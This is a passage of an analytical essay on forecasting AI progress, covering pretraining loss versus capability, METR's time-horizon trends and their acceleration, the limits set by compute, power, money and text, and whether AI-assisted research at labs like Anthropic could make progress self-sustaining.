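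These figures are consistent with the equal-loss comparisons, which didn't compare models whose later training differed this much. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning. So a forecast based on loss alone can be badly wrong about the finished model, even if Pachocki is right that a better predictor is a better starting point.

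Loss and the index move together in Anthropic's 2026 models. For the seven with both figures in 机器之心's report, including three that Anthropic has not released, the correlation is −0.95, and a fall of 0.01 in loss goes with a rise of about 5.6 points in the index. But Anthropic was improving its reinforcement learning over the same months, so both series would have risen or fallen with time anyway, as Facebook's users and revenue did. The straight line through these models also covers only about five months. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, it gives an index of about 155, but the three Claude Sonnet models in the table, from 2024 and early 2025, scored between 130 and 140.5, which is about 15 to 25 points lower.

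Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. This limits how useful loss is for safety, because ruling out a dangerous ability requires knowing the most a model can do, and that depends on what a developer, or anyone else with access to the weights, does after pretraining.

### Abilities matched to losses afterwards

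Even if later training never changed, we would still need to know which abilities come with a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Mowshowitz reports. GPT-4's coding forecast is a partial exception, but it concerned an ability that smaller models already had, and OpenAI predicted it from compute rather than loss. In 2023, no one made a comparable forecast that a loss of 0.76 would bring new mathematics; people learned this only when a model reached that loss.

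Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as losses enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November 2026. Pachocki's forecast doesn't name the capabilities, so almost any impressive result inside the window would seem to confirm it. To test the forecast properly, OpenAI would have to name specific tasks and predict success rates on them before training the model, as it did for GPT-4, and include some tasks that its current models always fail.

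## AI progress over time and its upward breaks

Forecasters can also track AI's abilities over time without using loss or compute, as Moore's law does for transistors. The best-known example is METR's law, in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows exponentially. METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. Both changes are upward breaks, and researchers disagree about whether they have the same cause.

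### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with results that a computer can check.

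AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the agent's chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's time horizon, since p is one half when t = h.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If β = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 20 percent of four-hour tasks and 6 percent of 16-hour tasks.

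A model with a 50 percent success rate can perform very unevenly across tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, with a logarithmic vertical axis, and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

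The result applies only to the kind of task METR tested. Thomas Kwa, who helped create the time horizon measure, reported in a January 2026 METR post on its limitations that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

### Scoring the seven-month forecast

If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from about an hour in March 2025, they would have reached about 7 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours that month. The seven-month trend would not reach 27 hours until December 2027, so the models were about 13 months ahead of it. Over the 20 months, horizons doubled every 4.2 months on average.

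At first, no one could have detected this miss from a single model. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The old trend line predicted a little over two hours for that date, which is inside the interval.

The comparison between 7 and 27 hours is also inexact, mainly because METR changed the tasks. Models had begun to complete most of the old tasks, and METR warned that it could not use them to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set, and ten-hour tasks in the two sets may not be equally hard for AI. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

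Even within one set of tasks, a tenfold increase in human time does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon could therefore jump from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed this easy range before March 2025, so it may have inflated the earlier growth in their horizons, but it cannot explain the growth from 1 hour to 27 hours.

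A forecast made in early 2026 did better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra recalled starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. About a month later, METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast too low. But the 27 hours METR reported in November is close to the original median. Like Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, Cotra's started from the latest measurement instead of the old trend line, so it already included the progress models had made by then.

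### Why the slope is steadier than the horizons

In a March 2026 post, METR checked how much its horizon estimates depend on modelling assumptions. The assumptions had large effects on the estimates for recent models, which are near the limit of what the tasks can measure.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |
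| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5 to 10% for others |
| Treat all tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10 to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The private-task check matters because some of the tasks have public solutions, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few public tasks about optimising AI code, which it is also good at elsewhere. METR therefore thinks the 40 percent drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

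METR's method can give a model a shorter time horizon when it does better on easy tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50 percent success at a longer task length.

The doubling time is much less sensitive to such errors. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the whole line moves down, but its slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks, but its 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours. If the measured horizon rose from 1 to 16 hours in 16 months, the true horizon doubled three times instead of four, and the doubling time was 5.3 months instead of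 4.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one for models from March 2023 to December 2025, and the doubling time changed only from 121 to 130 days.

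These corrections are far too small to raise the doubling time from 3.6 months back to seven. The main remaining doubt is whether errors depend on task length. Kwa passed on a warning from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The error could be in either direction. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high, which would make progress look too fast. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, their quick times would make those tasks look too short and progress too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

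### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

A doubling time is also sensitive to the dates included in the fit, so a better test is to ask which curve would have predicted later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports such a test on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
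- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the data up to some date and compared their predictions with the next six months of data, then added another data point and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

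On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

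The evidence that progress sped up is good, but the test cannot show what will happen next. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as two straight lines, and their forecasts later diverge sharply. Two straight lines imply a steady pace, while a hyperbola implies ever faster progress. The three measures that sped up also overlap, since all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2 may be the exception because developers had not trained models to work with so few attempts, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

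Epoch AI later estimated that the scores of the best reasoning models rose by 14 ECI points a year, against 6 for other models. There is no sign of a second acceleration in the first half of 2026. The highest score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15.0 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### A jump, a new slope, or several breaks

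The dates do not quite fit the explanation that reasoning models caused the 2024 break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, found that a bend in METR's data fits best in February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview. One reply suggested that reinforcement learning had already begun to help models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software but did not write out long reasoning. Epoch AI also warns that several changes came within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of use. There are too few models to date a bend precisely enough to separate these possible causes.

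Some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributed the speedup to reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. Once it had caught up, developers would no longer be able to increase reinforcement learning tenfold at little extra cost. If that happened soon, the speedup would put models less than a year ahead of the old trend.

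*METR time horizons now 10x year* used similar reasoning to forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but allowed for a longer period of fast growth. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would double about seven times, compared with about three and a half times at the old rate. They would end up roughly ten times longer than the old trend predicts, a gain that would take two more years at the old rate.

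By November 2026, models were already more than a year ahead, and the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. The estimate of less than a year was therefore too low, but the forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 could still come true.

The overall trend may also combine different breaks at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI came from OpenAI alone, that the scores of Anthropic's models did not start rising faster until late 2025, and that each company's slope roughly doubled only once. If so, Anthropic's acceleration might come from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier, and would not need a new explanation, such as AI agents speeding up the company's research.

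Epoch AI's scores partly support this. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But much of the speedup comes from the last model. If the second period ended 12 days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate would be about 16 points a year.

Fable 5 could therefore be a one-off jump rather than part of a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, looked at the same question using Anthropic's capability index, which includes unreleased models. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points quite well, while a jump alone did not.

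### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the losses by release date. Loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, where the lines meet, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how it fits the trend.

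Under the neural scaling law, if training compute grows by the same factor each year, loss falls by a smaller amount each year, because the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage. To make loss fall faster, a company has to increase compute more quickly or find ways to get more out of it.

But the first line averages over a very uneven period. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. It then hardly changed for almost three years, as Mowshowitz notes, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 predicted text about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later.

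The break looks much smaller if we count only the models that set new records. The last two rows of the table use the published losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| METR's line up to February 2026 | 0.022 |
| METR's line after February 2026 | 0.156 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.07 |

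By this comparison, progress sped up by a factor of less than two. The comparison is crude because it uses three models and leaves out the flat stretch between them. Still, it shows that much of METR's sevenfold figure comes from how little OpenAI's other models improved before 2026.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If models write code, run experiments and suggest improvements, researchers can find better training methods more quickly, and each better model helps them build the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers this effect at Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At OpenAI, the timing fits only loosely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a possible burst of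 breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, as early as 2027. The bend in the loss came a year before that, although AI could already have been helping in more modest ways.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all of this at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That is almost exactly when METR's line bends. gw considers this the default explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

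The recovery explanation fits the record well. It accounts for both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall without any change in the speed of research, and it also fits the small acceleration between record-setting models. But AI could still have helped by making the recovery quicker or larger.

The bend could also be partly an artefact of the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. A small sample is not a serious problem by itself, because every model is tested on the same text and an unlucky choice of passages affects them all. A change in training data is a bigger concern, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and training on more code could exaggerate a model's general progress. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as something developers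 can still improve.

OpenAI's switch to a new way of dividing text into tokens in 2024 may also have contributed to the break by hiding some of that year's progress and making METR's first line too flat. If each new token covered 3 percent more text, an equally good model's loss would be about 3 percent, or 0.027, higher, which is more than a year's progress on that line. But the switch cannot explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

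Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps to separate the effects of OpenAI's own history from causes that affect the whole industry. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

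This is what we would expect if OpenAI's steep fall in loss was largely a recovery from a stall. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic sped up too. Something else, whether more compute, help from AI or better data, seems to have sped up progress at both companies. The two companies' losses aren't comparable, so we can't tell from the curves how much of OpenAI's acceleration Anthropic shared.

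### A break in loss without a break in capability

If better prediction makes models more capable, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should also show up in capability indices, but METR sees no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses the tokens it writes while working on a problem. On both indices, models can write a lot before they answer, so a company can raise its scores by training models to reason at greater length, even if pretraining loss hardly changes. The researchers think that how much each kind of progress contributed to OpenAI's models has varied over time.

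Suppose the index rises 14 points a year. In 2025, almost all of the gain could have come from better use of output tokens, as it apparently did between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were nearly the same. In 2026, half could have come from better prediction and half from better use of tokens. The index would stay on a straight line through both years, even though loss began to fall much faster in 2026.

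This would reconcile the two records, but it relies on a coincidence. Gains from output tokens would have to slow at about the time that gains from prediction speed up, and by about the same amount. That might happen if a company moved chips and researchers from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. Otherwise, we would expect the index to rise faster too.

Researchers can test this explanation by limiting all models to very short answers, so that long reasoning cannot help. If the explanation is right, scores should be fairly flat through 2024 and 2025 and then rise quickly in 2026. Progress on WeirdML V2, which limits the number of attempts, did not speed up with the first reasoning models, which is consistent with the explanation. The explanation also implies that progress on it should have sped up since.

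### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The main explanations for the fall in OpenAI's loss make different predictions about data that companies already have or soon will.

| Evidence | If AI is speeding up research | If OpenAI is recovering from a stall | If the bend is an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on several kinds of text, measured per character | Bends on all of them | Bends on all of them | Bends much less outside OpenAI's code |
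| Loss at other companies | Falls faster wherever AI does much of the research | Falls faster only where pretraining had stalled | Depends on each company's text |
| Compute needed to reach a given loss | Falls faster each year | Drops once, then falls at the old rate | Shows no bend on other text |
| OpenAI's loss over the next few years | Keeps falling quickly | Slows when the backlog runs out | Depends on later changes to the training data |

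Raschka has asked OpenAI to plot the losses against training compute instead of date, which would turn the calendar law into an input law. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as earlier ones, OpenAI just used more compute. If they lie below it, OpenAI has found better methods or data, though the graph would not show whether people or AI found them. To learn that, researchers would need records of who or what proposed each improvement and how long it took to test.

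Future losses will also help. At 0.156 a year, the loss of OpenAI's public models would fall from 0.761 in November 2026 to 0.70 by about April 2027. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would not reach 0.70 until the second half of 2029. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732, so the old rate is unlikely to return immediately. But a backlog of improvements can produce one or two more strong models before it runs out, so a loss of 0.70 in spring 2027 would not prove that AI is driving the acceleration.

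## The inputs that AI trends depend on

A neural scaling law can hold exactly while progress slows, because companies may stop increasing inputs such as training compute. Forecasting AI progress therefore also requires forecasting the supply of chips, power, money and text, and how efficiently researchers will use them.

### Why steady progress gets more expensive

In the 2024 refit of the loss formula, reducible loss (the part above the floor E) falls as C^(−0.178), where C is training compute. Halving reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.16, and the table shows what further equal drops would require. The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020.

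| Reducible loss | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Increase needed for this step | Time for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1 | | |
| 0.14 | 2.1 | 2.1 times | 5.6 months |
| 0.12 | 5.0 | 2.4 times | 6.5 months |
| 0.10 | 14 | 2.8 times | 7.6 months |
| 0.08 | 49 | 3.5 times | 9.3 months |
| 0.06 | 250 | 5.0 times | 12 months |
| 0.04 | 2,400 | 9.8 times | 17 months |

When compute grows fivefold a year, reducible loss falls by 25 percent a year. For loss to fall by the same absolute amount each year, compute would have to grow faster and faster. If compute growth slowed from 5 times a year to 2.2 times, every step in the table would take twice as long, although every new model would still lie on the curve.

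### Chips and power

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run of known size. The run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Companies rarely publish such figures, so larger runs have probably taken place since.

Developers have increased compute by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs will probably stop helping first, since a model that trains for years would be out of date by the time it finished.

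The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023. If both trends continue, the share of the world's chips needed for the largest run will double each year.

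That share is still small. Longterm Wiki puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. If each H100 equivalent performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, the whole stock could repeat Grok 4's training in about a day. Spread over 100 days, the same training would need about 1 percent of the stock. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 16 percent after four years, and the run would compete for chips with paying customers and the company's own experiments.

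Power may become a problem at about the same time. The electricity needed to train leading models doubles roughly every year, according to Stanford University figures reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. On the same assumptions about chips, a 100-day training run there could use nearly five times as much compute as Grok 4 did, but training compute has recently grown by about that much every year.

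Four more doublings would raise the power required from 1.1 gigawatts to about 18, enough for some 18 million American homes. Developers can split a training run between sites, which makes the power easier to find but does not reduce the total. Epoch AI still expects the trends in compute, cost and power to continue through 2030.

### Money

Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, more slowly than compute, because chips have become more cost-effective. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure has grown faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI puts that growth at a factor of 4 a year, compared with 3 for OpenAI. If Anthropic kept up that pace for three more years, it would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year in late 2029, or roughly a twelfth of the current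 American economy. The growth rate must fall before long, even if AI is extremely profitable.

So far revenue has helped to pay for the growth. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But the AI100 report, which a panel of experts writes for Stanford every five years, concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way". Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel believes investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms without visibly affecting macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

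OpenAI's own plans, as of 2025, had its compute growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

### Text

Longterm Wiki puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that stock would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, or 54 times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year from July 2025, a training run would reach that level around the start of 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text would run out sooner.

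AI developers who run short of new text can repeat what they have, though with diminishing benefit, or choose it more carefully. One group of researchers claims a tenfold gain in efficiency from its best selection of web pages, but most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Models can also write new training text, and reinforcement learning can produce practice material in programming and mathematics, though much less in subjects where only a person can judge the result. A shortage of text would probably slow progress in some subjects more than others before it stopped progress in any.

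### Better algorithms, at a certain scale

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less compute. Researchers measure it by comparing an old training method with a new one. If the old method needs 10^22 operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs 10^21, the compute-equivalent gain is 10.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated such gains from hundreds of past models and found a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. They took a small modern model, undid improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch from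 LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers that language models now use. Even when they allowed generously for improvements they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

The missing gains appeared when they varied the scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss, which takes little compute to reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. The gain changes with scale whenever two methods have different exponents. If reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, the gain grows as C^(1−a/b). With a at 80 percent of b, a thousand times more compute makes the new method's advantage four times larger, even with no further invention.

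Their curves, extended to 2023 levels of compute, give a 352-fold gain from the transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain from the switch to Chinchilla's recipe. Improvements that help equally at every scale add only a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The earlier study had considered that exponents might change, but judged the effect negligible because including it hardly improved the fit. Historical data are a poor way to settle this, since compute grew over time, as production does in experience curves, which makes the effects of compute and date hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could vary compute separately. But their estimate for 2023 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it depends heavily on the LSTM's exponent, which few researchers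 have tried to measure. The direction of their result is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 88 percent.

The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that use "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

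This weakens one of the AI100 panel's conclusions. According to Constantin, the panel thinks that scaling is running short of high-quality data and that compute for the largest models costs too much, so it expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase. The growth rates above support its concern about cost. But if the best algorithms improve results only in large training runs, a company that stops scaling will also gain less from new algorithms, and may not discover which ones are good. Longer reasoning needs chips too, but the supply for it is growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times.

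### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this dependence into a forecast. In their model,

growth in time horizon = γ · (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) · growth in compute for experiments

Here γ is the return on effective compute, λ is the return on experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. All growth rates are logarithmic. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Under OpenAI's spending plans, the date when AI completes month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate moves from 2029 to 2033. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

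The forecast started from the old seven-month doubling time, and horizons have since grown about twice as fast. Under the model, this could happen only if compute also grew much faster, or if γ, λ or β changed. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility of AI doing the research itself, which could change the relation.

### AI doing AI research

Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but sustaining Moore's law still took more and more researchers. AI progress might not need ever more human researchers if AI can do the research itself.

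The best evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public evidence for this is mainly Anthropic's capability index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up was only 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities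 of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Like dprkay, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out a single jump with no change in slope afterwards.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, that guess implies that without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

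Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. METR's judgement deserves weight, but the published data are much stronger evidence for the speed-up than for its cause.

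If the cause is AI, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms. If each used to contribute half and compute growth has not changed, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, research output grows as the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
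3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times for researchers, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them and the square root in step 2 is an assumption.

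### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The loop between better AI and faster research can accelerate without more chips or people only if each round gains more from better AI than it loses to harder problems. In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, this kind of AI help works like a lower β. Halving β doubles algorithmic progress for the same growth in compute, but progress still fades if compute stops growing. The acceleration sustains itself only if β falls below zero. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast and still depend entirely on growing inputs.

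Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close the loop is to that threshold. To reach it, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9 percent. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that makes research 3.3 times as productive after a year, but reaching the threshold would require it to become 7 times as productive. They call the calculation rough and add that the gain per point appears to be rising.

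The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam argued that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam pointed out that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns diminish sharply, and that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. Better AI might therefore only prevent a slowdown. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

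METR's findings, published six weeks later, make it harder to argue that AI is only preventing a slowdown. The main claim could still be true, since the pace can double even when the loop is well below the threshold. But the estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak is hard to reconcile with Cunningham and colleagues' figures, in which the return on each point needs to rise by only about two-thirds. Naam cites their model, so much of the disagreement must come from the estimates used in it or from how each side measures the loop's strength.

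Tom Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, takes a position between these in *Updates from METR report*. He treats the doubling as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. The doubling does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

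Scale-dependent algorithms are another reason for doubt, because past gains relied on growing compute, which a self-sustaining loop would not have. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson argues that the resulting error is probably small. He imagines a company that trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should run the new algorithms at the 2025 level of compute, where they might be 2.5 times as efficient.

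The numbers are invented, and Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress. He is right, though, that a comparison over one year exaggerates much less than Gundlach and colleagues' comparison over a decade. But a drop from 3.3 to 2.5 still slows progress by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would matter if the loop were close to the threshold. Companies could settle this by publishing the results of such tests.

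The time each round of improvement takes also limits the loop. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. As long as training runs and experiments take weeks or months, as they do now, progress could be extremely fast without being explosive in this sense.

### Sudden and gradual failures

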